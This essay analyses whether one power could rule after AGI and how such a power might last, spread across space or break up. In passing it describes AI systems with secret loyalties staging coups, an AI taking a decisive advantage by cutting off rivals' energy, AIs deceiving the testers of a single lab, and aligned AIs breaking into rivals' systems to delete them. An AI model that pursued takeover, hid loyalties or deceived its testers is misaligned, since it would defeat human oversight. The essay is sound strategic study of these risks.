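In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considers whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or only by accident. In extracts from the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat.

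Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because each new leader must be as committed as the last. If the regime has freer rivals, it must let future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may weaken their commitment. He concludes that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved the problem of succession. He considers movement towards world government the most dangerous political development, because a world government's future leaders would have no outside world to learn from.

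AI could almost completely remove the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Copies like these would also protect a ruler from coups. Caplan points out in his lecture notes that in almost all dictatorships many other people have some power, and the dictator risks a coup if he ignores them. Machines that never changed sides would remove that risk, and popular revolts against them would be hopeless. MacAskill thinks there might not even be attempts at revolt, because most of the population would probably be AIs that the regime had designed to support it. The regime would then have little need to watch them.

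Economic failure is harder to assess because it seldom brings down a government by itself. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. In a post for Econlib (2009), Caplan attributed the Soviet collapse to Gorbachev's failed reforms rather than to the American arms build-up. He thought that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept the Communists in power forever. If so, the poor economy mattered mostly because it gave Gorbachev a reason to try reform. An AGI with fixed goals might try economic reforms too, but it would not give up any control to do so.

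A singleton would escape foreign conquest and competition simply by having no rivals, but an AI dictatorship in one country would still face both.

In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan recalled giving a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. This figure combines the chance that one forms with the chance that it lasts. If he thought one had a 20 per cent chance of forming, for example, he would be giving it a 25 per cent chance of lasting that long once formed. The estimate does not cover other kinds of singleton.

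### The first few decades

A new singleton would be most vulnerable before it had all these technologies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says it would be very hard for a regime to gain control of much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

MacAskill replies that a government could secure its power in stages. If a world government can make itself very likely to stay in power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers might build widespread surveillance to stop terrorists from making bioweapons, for instance, and then find that it also protects them from their opponents.

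Whether this works depends on how quickly the danger falls. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or just over 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

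MacAskill gives some reasons to expect the danger to fall over time. New technology has often upset old regimes, but there would be no more surprises of this kind once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could. Advanced AI would also help rulers predict natural disasters and avoid mistakes. These are good reasons to expect a very old singleton to be safer than a new one, but they give little reason to expect a new one to survive a period of explosive technological change.

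### A lasting power and lasting values

A single power could last for a million years while its values changed completely. A democratic world republic, for example, could keep its monopoly on force through thousands of changes of government.

A coup could have a similar effect. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes the risk of AI systems having secret loyalties to particular people. If the AI systems in a world government's army had such loyalties, those people could replace the government overnight. The world would still be a singleton, but perhaps one with very different goals.

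Values can also last without a single power, as Christianity outlived the Roman Empire that adopted it. After AGI, several countries could each use an AGI to enforce the country's own constitution, and if defence were much easier than attack, none could impose its values on the others. Two countries could also make a treaty permanent by aligning all their military and police AIs with it. Each would have to understand the other's AIs well enough to verify this, which nobody can do yet.

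Individuals might also fix their own values. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could change his beliefs. If people like that lived forever and held power, their values would persist even without an institution to enforce them.

MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of a particular ruler or regime. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a fairly moderate estimate, since two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

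### What could still break a singleton up

An AGI that ruled the world would need a vast number of subordinate AIs. An AI that runs mines learns different things from one that runs courts, so their values could diverge, as Hanson argued about superorganisms. Regularly comparing them with the original AGI might reveal the divergence. Resetting an AI to an earlier state could reverse it, but would also erase what the AI had learned about its job, so frequent resets would make the singleton less competent. Distant colonies would be even harder to keep loyal.

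Using identical copies creates a different danger. Suppose 1,000 independent commanders each have a 1 per cent chance of rebelling in a crisis. About ten will rebel, and the other 990 can probably stop them. If the commanders are copies of one AI and face exactly the same situation, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all rebel and a 99 per cent chance that none does. Over 100 independent crises of this kind, the singleton would have a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one rebellion by all its commanders. Disagreement among the copies is more likely to split the world, though, because commanders who all rebelled for the same reason might form another singleton.

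An AGI could also keep the same goal but apply it differently over time. Suppose a constitution forbids killing citizens, and somebody pauses an emulation for 1,000 years. The original AGI would have to decide whether that counts as killing, even if its makers never thought about emulations. Identical copies would presumably give the same answer to the same question, but the answer might depend on how the case was presented and which cases came before it. Over many centuries, whoever prepared the cases could change what the constitution meant without changing the AGI's weights.

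A singleton might also decay. According to Bostrom, the damage is limited when one state stagnates today because other states can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, better technology can reach it from abroad, and its reformers can point to more successful societies. None of these would help a stagnant singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

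But a decaying singleton could last much longer than a decaying country. A badly run country usually falls because someone else takes advantage of its weakness, and a singleton has no rivals to do so. One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib cited ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egypt split into competing kingdoms several times during that period despite its isolation, though its rulers had no machines to enforce their orders in distant provinces.

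Some threats would destroy any government. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate every possible agency, whatever that agency did. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe, perhaps through heat death, when no energy is left in a form that can be used to process information. Another is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space with different physics would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

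The blog argues that if a threat such as heat death is unpreventable, no agency can meet Bostrom's condition of being able to prevent all threats to itself. This is correct if we read the condition literally, but then nothing would count as a singleton. The condition makes more sense if it covers only threats that a sufficiently capable agency could prevent. Heat death is also so far off that it would hardly affect whether a singleton could last for a million years.

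### A singleton with a time limit

Matolcsi expects a worldwide monopoly of force to emerge, and wants whoever gains it to stop AI development for a long time. AIs would enforce the halt and keep the peace, but leave other decisions to people.

He thinks a data centre full of AIs about as capable as very talented people might be enough for this job. If we could upload minds, he says, he would trust some people to do it, even with a billion copies of them. He thinks superintelligence is much harder to make safe, because each generation of AIs would have to align the next until nobody could understand the results.

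The obvious danger is that the pause never ends. Matolcsi suggests setting dates in advance, such as 100 years for the next increase in AI capabilities and 200 years for the first colonising ship. These steps would go ahead unless 80 per cent of the population voted against them. More powerful AI would therefore go ahead even if 79 per cent of people voted against it because they thought it was still too dangerous. This is an odd rule for Matolcsi, who thinks rushing to superintelligence is a bigger risk than permanent stagnation.

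The dates in his proposal would also end only the halt, which is one of the singleton's policies, and the singleton could keep its monopoly of force after that.

One commenter objected that stagnation could be permanent if the dominant party cared more about keeping power than about improving the world, which the commenter thought likely of today's political leaders and heads of AI companies. Preset dates would not help if such a party could cancel them, so the peacekeeping AIs would have to enforce the dates even against the people who put them in charge.

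Another commenter thought that once AIs had so much power, people could no longer decide whether AI development continued. The AIs would either be good enough to manage the next step themselves or have already doomed us. Matolcsi replied that a narrow peacekeeping job requires far less trust than building a superintelligence that will shape galaxies. He is convincing about the difference in difficulty, but the peacekeepers would still need enough force to defeat any human army, so even a modest flaw in their goals could be impossible to correct.

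He also considered whether the peacekeepers might drift out of alignment during a long pause. He would be very surprised if AIs that failed to stop their own drift could have built superintelligence safely instead. That is a good argument against giving the same AIs the harder job of building superintelligence, but it does not show that they would stay reliable for 100 years. The objection he took most seriously was that our descendants might never feel ready for superintelligence, and he replied that in that case perhaps they should not build it.

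As a more general safeguard, MacAskill suggests making major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as ours would experience 19 years in about a week, and MacAskill notes that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation.

His example of a temporary arrangement that worked is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project. But Intelsat's members were sovereign states that could have refused to sign the permanent agreements. Under a singleton,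 nobody else could enforce an expiry date, so people would have to trust the singleton's own AIs to give up power. That trust would be reasonable only if people knew how to give an AI a goal and keep it fixed, and a dictator could use the same knowledge to rule forever.

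## Light-speed limits and the race to settle space

Nothing travels faster than light, so distance limits how closely any government can supervise its colonies. A government that sends an order to a colony at distance *d* must wait at least 2*d*/*c* for a reply, where *c* is the speed of light.

| Destination | Distance | Order and reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 light minutes | 45 minutes |
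| The nearest star | 4.2 light years | 8.5 years |
| The far edge of the Milky Way | about 75,000 light years | about 150,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 5 million years |

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler, who observes that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. By that standard, one government could easily run the planets of the solar system, since messages between them take hours at most. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long as Kohler's limit. If a colony in Andromeda rebelled, the government on Earth would not find out for 2.5 million years, and its fleet would need at least as long again to get there, giving the rebels at least 5 million years to prepare.

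A singleton that ruled by sending orders would therefore tend to break up as it spread. By Bostrom's definition, independent colonies within reach of Earth would end it. To survive, it would have to send out colonies that did what it wanted without waiting for instructions.

### Regions that can never reply

Some colonies could never reply, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can see. Anyone who travels more than half that distance can never come back or get a message home. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie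 beyond this halfway point.

In about 150 billion years, the Milky Way will be in contact only with the rest of the Local Group, some 55 galaxies that gravity holds together, and even the nearest galaxies beyond the group will be out of reach. Other groups will lose contact with their neighbours at around the same time. These limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, which is the standard view among cosmologists, though Ord warns that it is not settled.

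The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a colony could exchange with its home galaxy before expansion cuts them off. Let *R* be the farthest that light leaving today can ever travel, and let colonists spread at a speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light. The flight to a colony at distance *d* uses up *d*/*v* of that range, and each message uses up another *d*. The farthest colony that can exchange *n* messages, counting each direction separately, is therefore at

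*d* = *vR*/(1 + *vn*)

The colonists eventually settle everything within *vR*, so the share of their territory that can exchange *n* messages is 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

| Speed of settlement | Can send a message home | Can also get a reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Almost 100% | 12.5% | 4% |

The same limit applies to orders from home. If a colony is too far away to send even one message home, any order that reaches it must leave home before the colonists arrive. Closer colonies have much more time to communicate. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and one in a supercluster 230 million light years away could exchange about 70.

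Olson points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing by settling places that could never send anything back, so it would presumably stop before reaching them. Colonies that each saw some value in settling the next galaxy would keep going, even if their goals changed along the way. A single power might therefore settle much less of the universe than many independent ones would.

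Bostrom's definition also allows several singletons to exist if they are out of causal contact. After 150 billion years, one group of galaxies could have a singleton while another had thousands of competing powers, and neither could affect the other.

### Hanson's race

Long before then, independent colonists might compete for empty star systems. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this competition. In the model, a colony grows for a time at an "oasis," a place worth settling, then spends its resources on launching ships, called "seeds," and loses most of them to dust, radiation and breakdowns.

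Suppose a colony that waits 200 years can produce 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives the journey. The colony would then found two new colonies on average. A colony that launched as soon as it had 500 seeds would still found one on average. Its descendants would reach the next oasis earlier, and after many generations they would be the only ones left at the frontier. In Hanson's notation, selection favours the strategy with the largest *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between one generation and the next and *T* is the time between them, provided that each colony founds at least one successor on average.

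At the edge of settlement, each colony founds only one successor on average. In the example, colonists put everything they have into 500 seeds and lose 499 of them. A colony that spent a tenth of its resources on its inhabitants' happiness would take longer to produce its seeds and would fall behind.

This result depends on several assumptions. Colonists must differ in their values or change them over time, and each colony must be free to act on its own values. The process must continue long enough that selection determines who is at the frontier. Technology must have stopped improving. The last assumption is that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first seed to land keeps the oasis. Hanson defends it by pointing out how hard it would be to police ships that fly at a large fraction of the speed of light.

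Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists at the frontier would use only resources that quickly yield more seeds, and anyone left behind would hurry to catch up. Much of the stars' light and mass could remain unused because collecting it would take too long. So the first wave might waste less than the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves with different preferences might follow and use what was left, and that he did not study them carefully.

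Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent this race. It could decide who may launch, divide up the destinations in advance, and give every colony the same goals, which would remove most of the conditions Hanson's model needs. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era would have to come before the first serious launches, because hardly anything except a message can overtake a probe flying at close to the speed of light.

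A singleton would also have plenty of time to plan. Ord calculates that each year of delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. Rivals could not wait as long, because a ship that left a year late might find every destination occupied.

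### How soon could settlement start?

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that intergalactic settlement might take surprisingly few resources. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post about their paper, they thought one solar system had enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send a probe to every star in its galaxy.

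A rough calculation shows why this is at least possible. The kinetic energy of a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules. Sending one to each of 20 billion galaxies would take the Sun's entire output for about 12 minutes. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the same launches would take nearly eight hours of output. These figures leave out energy lost during launch and the fuel needed to slow down on arrival, which could be far larger.

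The slow part would be building machines to collect so much sunlight. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts and the Sun produces about 4 × 10²⁶, so our power supply would have to double about 45 times to match the Sun's output. That would take 45 years if it doubled every year after AGI, and less than four years if it doubled every month. Settlement could therefore begin within a human lifetime of AGI, if machines can build machines as quickly as some of the forecasts discussed earlier suggest.

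Direct flights also weaken Hanson's argument, because selection needs many generations. Suppose one type of colony founds 1 per cent more successors per generation than another. After 2,000 short hops across the Milky Way, the first type would outnumber the second by more than 400 million to one, but after two long hops it would be only 2 per cent ahead. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) draws this contrast between Hanson's model and the one Sandberg developed with Armstrong, which has few generations and uses limited resources. But he adds that the model with Armstrong does not optimise for speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. With few generations, the values of whoever launches first would matter more, since selection would have less chance to replace them.

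### Attack and defence between the stars

Whether independent colonies could coexist depends partly on how hard it is for one to attack another. Millidge thinks that defence mostly wins over long distances once the defender has had time to build up. The attacker must bring its weapons, while the defender can draw on a whole star. A watchful defender also gets some warning, because light from the launch arrives before the fleet does. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a fleet from the nearest star would arrive about 15 days after that light, and one from Andromeda about 25,000 years after it.

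But destroying a colony may be much easier than conquering it. A one-tonne object at that speed has as much energy as about 130,000 one-megaton bombs. A colony could protect itself by spreading out over many small habitats, which would be harder to hit than a planet.

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make human extinction more likely, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed, though it agrees that any plan for space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. Millidge's view of defence, if right, supports the reply, because neighbours who cannot conquer each other have less reason to strike first.

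Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that someone with the best possible technology could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everything it reached. If this is possible, every independent power with the necessary technology is a potential threat to all the others within reach, however well defended they are.

### Control of the first launches

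If established colonies are nearly impossible to conquer, the launches of self-replicating probes could decide who owns most of the universe. Millidge argues that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at this stage even if nobody had gained one when AGI arrived. If it could stop its rivals from launching probes, its own would take nearly everything within reach, even if the rivals survived on Earth. He suggests that an AI might block their launches by controlling most of the Sun's energy and cutting off their supply.

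He expects the ban would have to last thousands or perhaps millions of years, until the first colonies were too strong for latecomers to displace. It would have to last so long partly because better ships could overtake earlier ones. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light takes 1.11 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. A probe at 99 per cent takes 1.01 billion years, so it could leave 100 million years later and still arrive first.

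Cutting off a rival's energy would probably not stop it from settling space. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in two weeks, leaving out losses and fuel for braking. One probe that got through could copy itself on arrival and launch many more. The leader would have to detect and stop every attempt, perhaps inside the rival's own territory, for longer than any state has existed. A power that could do that could very probably also prevent its rivals from threatening it, so they would hardly count as independent. Several powers would more plausibly remain on Earth if the leader only had a long head start and excellent ships, but then it could not be sure of keeping everything.

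### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system, to keep order without sending messages or fleets. Each AI's job would be similar to that of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

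The space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, briefly suggests that such an AI could stop a colony from sending out probes to seize other people's property. Forethought extends the AI's duties to preventing wasteful races, weapons that could destroy whole regions of the universe, and astronomical amounts of suffering.

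The nightwatchman would work as follows:

1. It keeps a decisive strategic advantage within its colony, which may mean monitoring heavy industry and every new superintelligence.
2. It audits how the colonists use computers and other resources, and blocks anything the code forbids.
3. It lets a probe leave only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing.
4. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, such as a vote of all the colonies.

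Nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts. Suppose somebody on Earth agrees to create happy beings in return for a favour from somebody in Andromeda. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the news takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and the honest partner may have kept creating happy beings all that time. Nightwatchmen at both ends could check that each side was doing its part. They might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research.

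Forethought wants the enforcers to be local because punishment from a distance would come too late, and because even a rare failure becomes likely across so many colonies. If a billion settled galaxies each had a one in 100 million chance of producing a civilisation that tortures people on a vast scale, we should expect ten such civilisations. If the chances were independent, the probability of none would be about one in 22,000.

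The same arithmetic makes the nightwatchman's own job extremely hard. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If each had a nightwatchman with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of failing, between 1,000 and 100,000 would still fail. That might be tolerable if the failures only allowed crimes like tax evasion, but one could be too many if it let somebody trigger vacuum decay. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make the nightwatchmen reliable enough.

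If every nightwatchman were a copy of the same program, their failures would probably not be independent, since one bug could affect them all. Forethought suggests that people could build several very different designs to enforce the same code. But each extra design adds another chance of a fatal flaw. Variety therefore helps most against a bug that would turn all the nightwatchmen into tyrants, and least against a weapon that needs to be fired only once.

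Surveillance is another drawback. A colony could have any government it liked, but it could not keep its large factories or data centres private from the nightwatchman. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. This condition is sensible but very demanding, since nobody today can guarantee that even for a much weaker AI.

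### Would the nightwatchmen be one power?

The nightwatchmen would come close to passing Bostrom's tests, even though they would have no capital or ruler and most would never exchange a message. No colonist could overthrow one, and together the nightwatchmen would control who may take which territory. Like a minimal enforcer that holds back, they could do far more than their code requires, so it seems fairest to call them one power that deliberately leaves most decisions to others.

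Whether they stayed one power would depend on the updates. A vote that included Andromeda would take 7.5 million years, because the announcement, the ballots and the result would each have to make a one-way trip. Forethought acknowledges that distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive updates at all. Suppose nearby colonies adopt a new speed limit for probes, and colonies a billion light years away don't hear of it for over a billion years. Until then, two sets of nightwatchmen would enforce different laws, and their probes might meet. A code that could never change would prevent this, but the colonies would have to live with any mistakes in it.

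Forethought therefore wants people to settle the code only after long reflection, and to delay expansion until they understand the dangers. The nightwatchmen might also switch themselves off once their galaxies had drifted out of contact. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others, and most of the people who will ever live might live after that point. But nobody would be left to prevent torture within each galaxy.

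Nightwatchmen could maintain a single order across enormous distances but could not create one on a divided Earth, so the proposal also needs every power that can launch a probe to agree to it, or someone strong enough to make them. Forethought warns that a nightwatchman sent too late might not be able to catch or overpower colonists who left without one. If one country refused to put nightwatchmen on its probes, the others would have to stop its launches or accept that part of the universe would be outside the system.

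### Critics of AI 2040's plan for space

Nightwatchmen who protect property also protect the initial division of it. In *AI 2040*'s epilogue, people can sell their claims to resources in space, and some buy up other people's galaxies. One critic objects that this would turn wealth from before AGI into a permanent class system. Because energy would ultimately limit how long a mind could keep running, the critic argues, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic compares this to post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control.

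The critic would ban the sale of these claims, or hand out space in stages, starting with the nearest 1,000 light years. The supplement also considers a waiting period before people may sell, and distributing 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. It acknowledges that if people expect bargaining power to determine their shares, they may spend the most dangerous years of AI development seeking more of it. Staged distribution seems the better remedy, because later generations could correct early mistakes, but it would still need enforcers to stop anyone from taking the undistributed parts first.

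Another critic worries that an agreement between the United States and China could give a dictator permanent control of China's share, including perhaps 10⁵² future people. The supplement would forbid some abuses everywhere, such as torture and slavery. It says a superintelligence might have to think hard about where to draw the line, for example about which experiences count as bad. Even a perfect definition would allow a great deal of oppression short of torture. In an ordinary multipolar world, a dictatorship might eventually lose a war or lose its people to emigration, but here the nightwatchmen would protect its borders from conquest. Whether people could emigrate would depend on the code, and a right to leave might help them more than banning more kinds of cruelty.

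### Meeting another civilisation

Any of these plans could conflict with those of an alien civilisation. If a singleton from Earth expanded until its territory met that of aliens it could not overrule, it would become one of two great powers and again face the problems of trust and deterrence it had solved at home. If Earth's colonies were already independent, the aliens would be one more power among many, though a common threat might unite some of the colonies.

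Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studies how two expanding civilisations limit each other. He finds that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation would mean it will take some of the space we could otherwise have settled. Faster ships would not always help, since beyond some point they benefit the civilisation that started first more than the one that started later. If we saw two such civilisations far enough apart in the sky, they might eventually trap us between them.

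*Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) shows that expanding civilisations could already fill a substantial fraction of the universe without any being visible from here, so seeing none would not prove that we are alone. Civilisations that expand at almost the speed of light arrive soon after the first light from their expansion. If one set out at 99 per cent of the speed of light from a billion light years away, we would have only about 10 million years of warning, ignoring the expansion of space.

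Even a singleton has some reason to hurry, though not much, because aliens may also be expanding. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed, close to that of light, and one starts a million years later than it could have. The border where they meet shifts about half a million light years towards the late starter. If they began two billion light years apart, the late starter loses 0.05 per cent of the distance it would have covered. A singleton could accept that loss if it used the time to make its probes safer, whereas rival powers on Earth would probably not wait even a decade for each other.

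## Which is safer for humanity, one power or many?

A singleton could be likely and still be worth preventing. Bostrom thinks one will probably form, but that it could be good, bad or neutral. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to make a single winner less likely, though their model of attack and defence often predicts one.

Comparing the most likely singletons with the most likely multipolar worlds is harder but more useful than comparing a good example of one with a bad example of the other, such as a democratic world republic with a standoff between nuclear-armed dictators, or a peaceful league of democracies with a misaligned machine.

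### What one power could prevent

Bostrom favours a good singleton mainly because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not. His examples include the wasteful race for space that Hanson modelled, arms races, extreme inequality and harmful evolutionary pressure. An arms race could end in extinction if the weapons were powerful enough.

Bostrom argues that creating a singleton before anyone has superintelligence could prevent inequality. If one state or small group gets superintelligence while the world is still divided, it could harm everyone else or take enormous resources, and it might become a singleton in the process. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. His argument supports an early agreement to create a singleton, but not letting someone win the race to superintelligence.

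Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that evolutionary competition will always favour things we value. A singleton could change which kinds of agent multiply, for example by taxing agents that have no hobbies, as he suggests. The tax need not be heavy. If agents without hobbies grow their holdings by 10 per cent per period and agents with hobbies by 9 per cent, taking a little under 1 per cent of the first group's holdings each period would make both grow at the same rate.

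Bostrom's main warning is that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state goes bad, the damage is limited if other states survive, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does. He adds that some singletons would need expensive extra layers of bureaucracy, whose cost might exceed the benefits of coordination.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds several dangers to each side. A single organisation in charge of AGI would be an obvious target for attack or extortion, and the contest to lead it would favour ruthless people. But in a world of many powers, far more actors could obtain AI-designed diseases or cyberweapons. The post suggests that many powers may be the lesser evil, partly because "unipolar" governments have historically tended towards totalitarianism. That history is weak evidence, since there has never been a singleton. Past totalitarian states had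 rivals abroad, so their crimes mostly show the danger of concentrating power within a country.

### If one AGI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many powers with a thought experiment in which every new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity's ruler will be aligned. If a large population of AGIs survives, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some powerful allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a critical mass of allies might be enough, even without a majority, and that humanity could also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

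The hope that some AGIs would side with humanity against misaligned ones depends on alignment failures being at least partly independent. If all the AGIs are trained in similar ways, one flaw could affect all of them.

| Number of AGIs | How their alignment is related | Chance that at least one is aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | 10% |
| 10 | Independent | 65% |
| 100 | Independent | over 99.9% |
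| 100 | 80% chance that all share the same result, otherwise independent | 28% |
| 100 | All aligned or all misaligned | 10% |

Models from separate companies can share a flaw, and this has already happened on a small scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but people posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

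Even if the AGIs fail independently, a safe minority of 10 per cent might not be able to protect anyone. Let *p* be the chance that it can. Humanity's chance of safety is then *p* with a large, independent population and 10 per cent with a single AGI, so many powers are safer only if *p* is above 10 per cent. Shared flaws make the difference smaller but do not reverse it. With an 80 per cent chance of a shared result, the chance of safety is 8 per cent plus a fifth of *p*. That is 18 per cent if *p* is 50 per cent, and 9 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent, which is slightly worse than with a single AGI.

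Two considerations suggest that *p* could be fairly high. The misaligned AGIs might all want different things, which could make the aligned tenth the largest bloc. Keeping humans alive would also take only a tiny share of the resources that AGIs could eventually command. But humans are much easier to kill than software with backups, and one successful engineered disease could be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AGIs. They say that gambling once on a single AGI might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

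The answer also depends on what we want from the future. If aligned AGIs end up with a tenth of all resources, the expected amount under aligned control is the same as with a 10 per cent chance of an aligned singleton. Someone who cares only about that amount should be indifferent between the two, but someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should strongly prefer the guaranteed tenth, provided the aligned AGIs can keep it.

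The thought experiment also assumes that an AGI is equally likely to be aligned in both worlds. Forethought points out that a developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous stage. It might then have a better than 10 per cent chance of success, while a developer in a close race might have a lower one. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would test its systems less thoroughly than an ecosystem of developers and users, and so might be easier for an AI to deceive. If a lone leader had a 40 per cent chance of success and racing developers had 5 per cent each, the case for many powers would hold only if the aligned AGIs were much more capable allies.

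### More than one attempt at alignment

Millidge argues that many powers leave room for trial and error, which is another reason to expect the odds to change. Suppose developers have a 10 per cent chance of aligning their first AGI and learn enough from each failure to add 10 percentage points to the next attempt. They would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding within four attempts. If each failure had a 20 per cent chance of being catastrophic, their chance of success would fall to 49 per cent, still far better than the 10 per cent from a single attempt.

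Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who exist in every society but do not usually run it. A high-trust society can restrain them because most people cooperate. The comparison works only if most AIs are well behaved.

An early success might not last either. AIs will learn from each other and revise their opinions, and Millidge worries that even random changes would usually take them further from human values, because there are many more ways to differ from those values than to share them. A multipolar world therefore gives people more chances to correct a bad AI, but there are also more ways for a good AI to become bad.

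He also argues that many of the precautions that stop a misaligned AI from harming us would, paradoxically, stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned competitors. If every AI company has excellent security, neither a rogue AI nor a friendly one can break in and delete its rivals. Good defences therefore make a world of many powers more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

The loss from blocking a takeover depends on which AI would otherwise have won. If the first AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, blocking its takeover is nine times as likely to prevent a bad takeover as a good one. The loss is also smaller if people can choose to give an aligned AI access to their systems. The American government could let an AI it trusts search every American datacentre for rogue systems, without the AI having to attack anybody. China would be unlikely to give an American AI the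 same access, so the paradox is most serious between rival states.

Millidge also concludes that if a singleton is likely to be bad, racing can be good even for a developer that cannot win, because a smaller gap gives the leader less time to gain a decisive advantage. That effect is real, but the extra competitor may also push the leader to skip safety work. A developer would need to know which effect is larger before using the argument to justify racing.

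### Disasters without a takeover

Many powers could also ruin humanity without any of them trying to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. Wars and economies are examples of what he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", which continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. If one company refuses to cut its costs, another can take its place, and competition continues.

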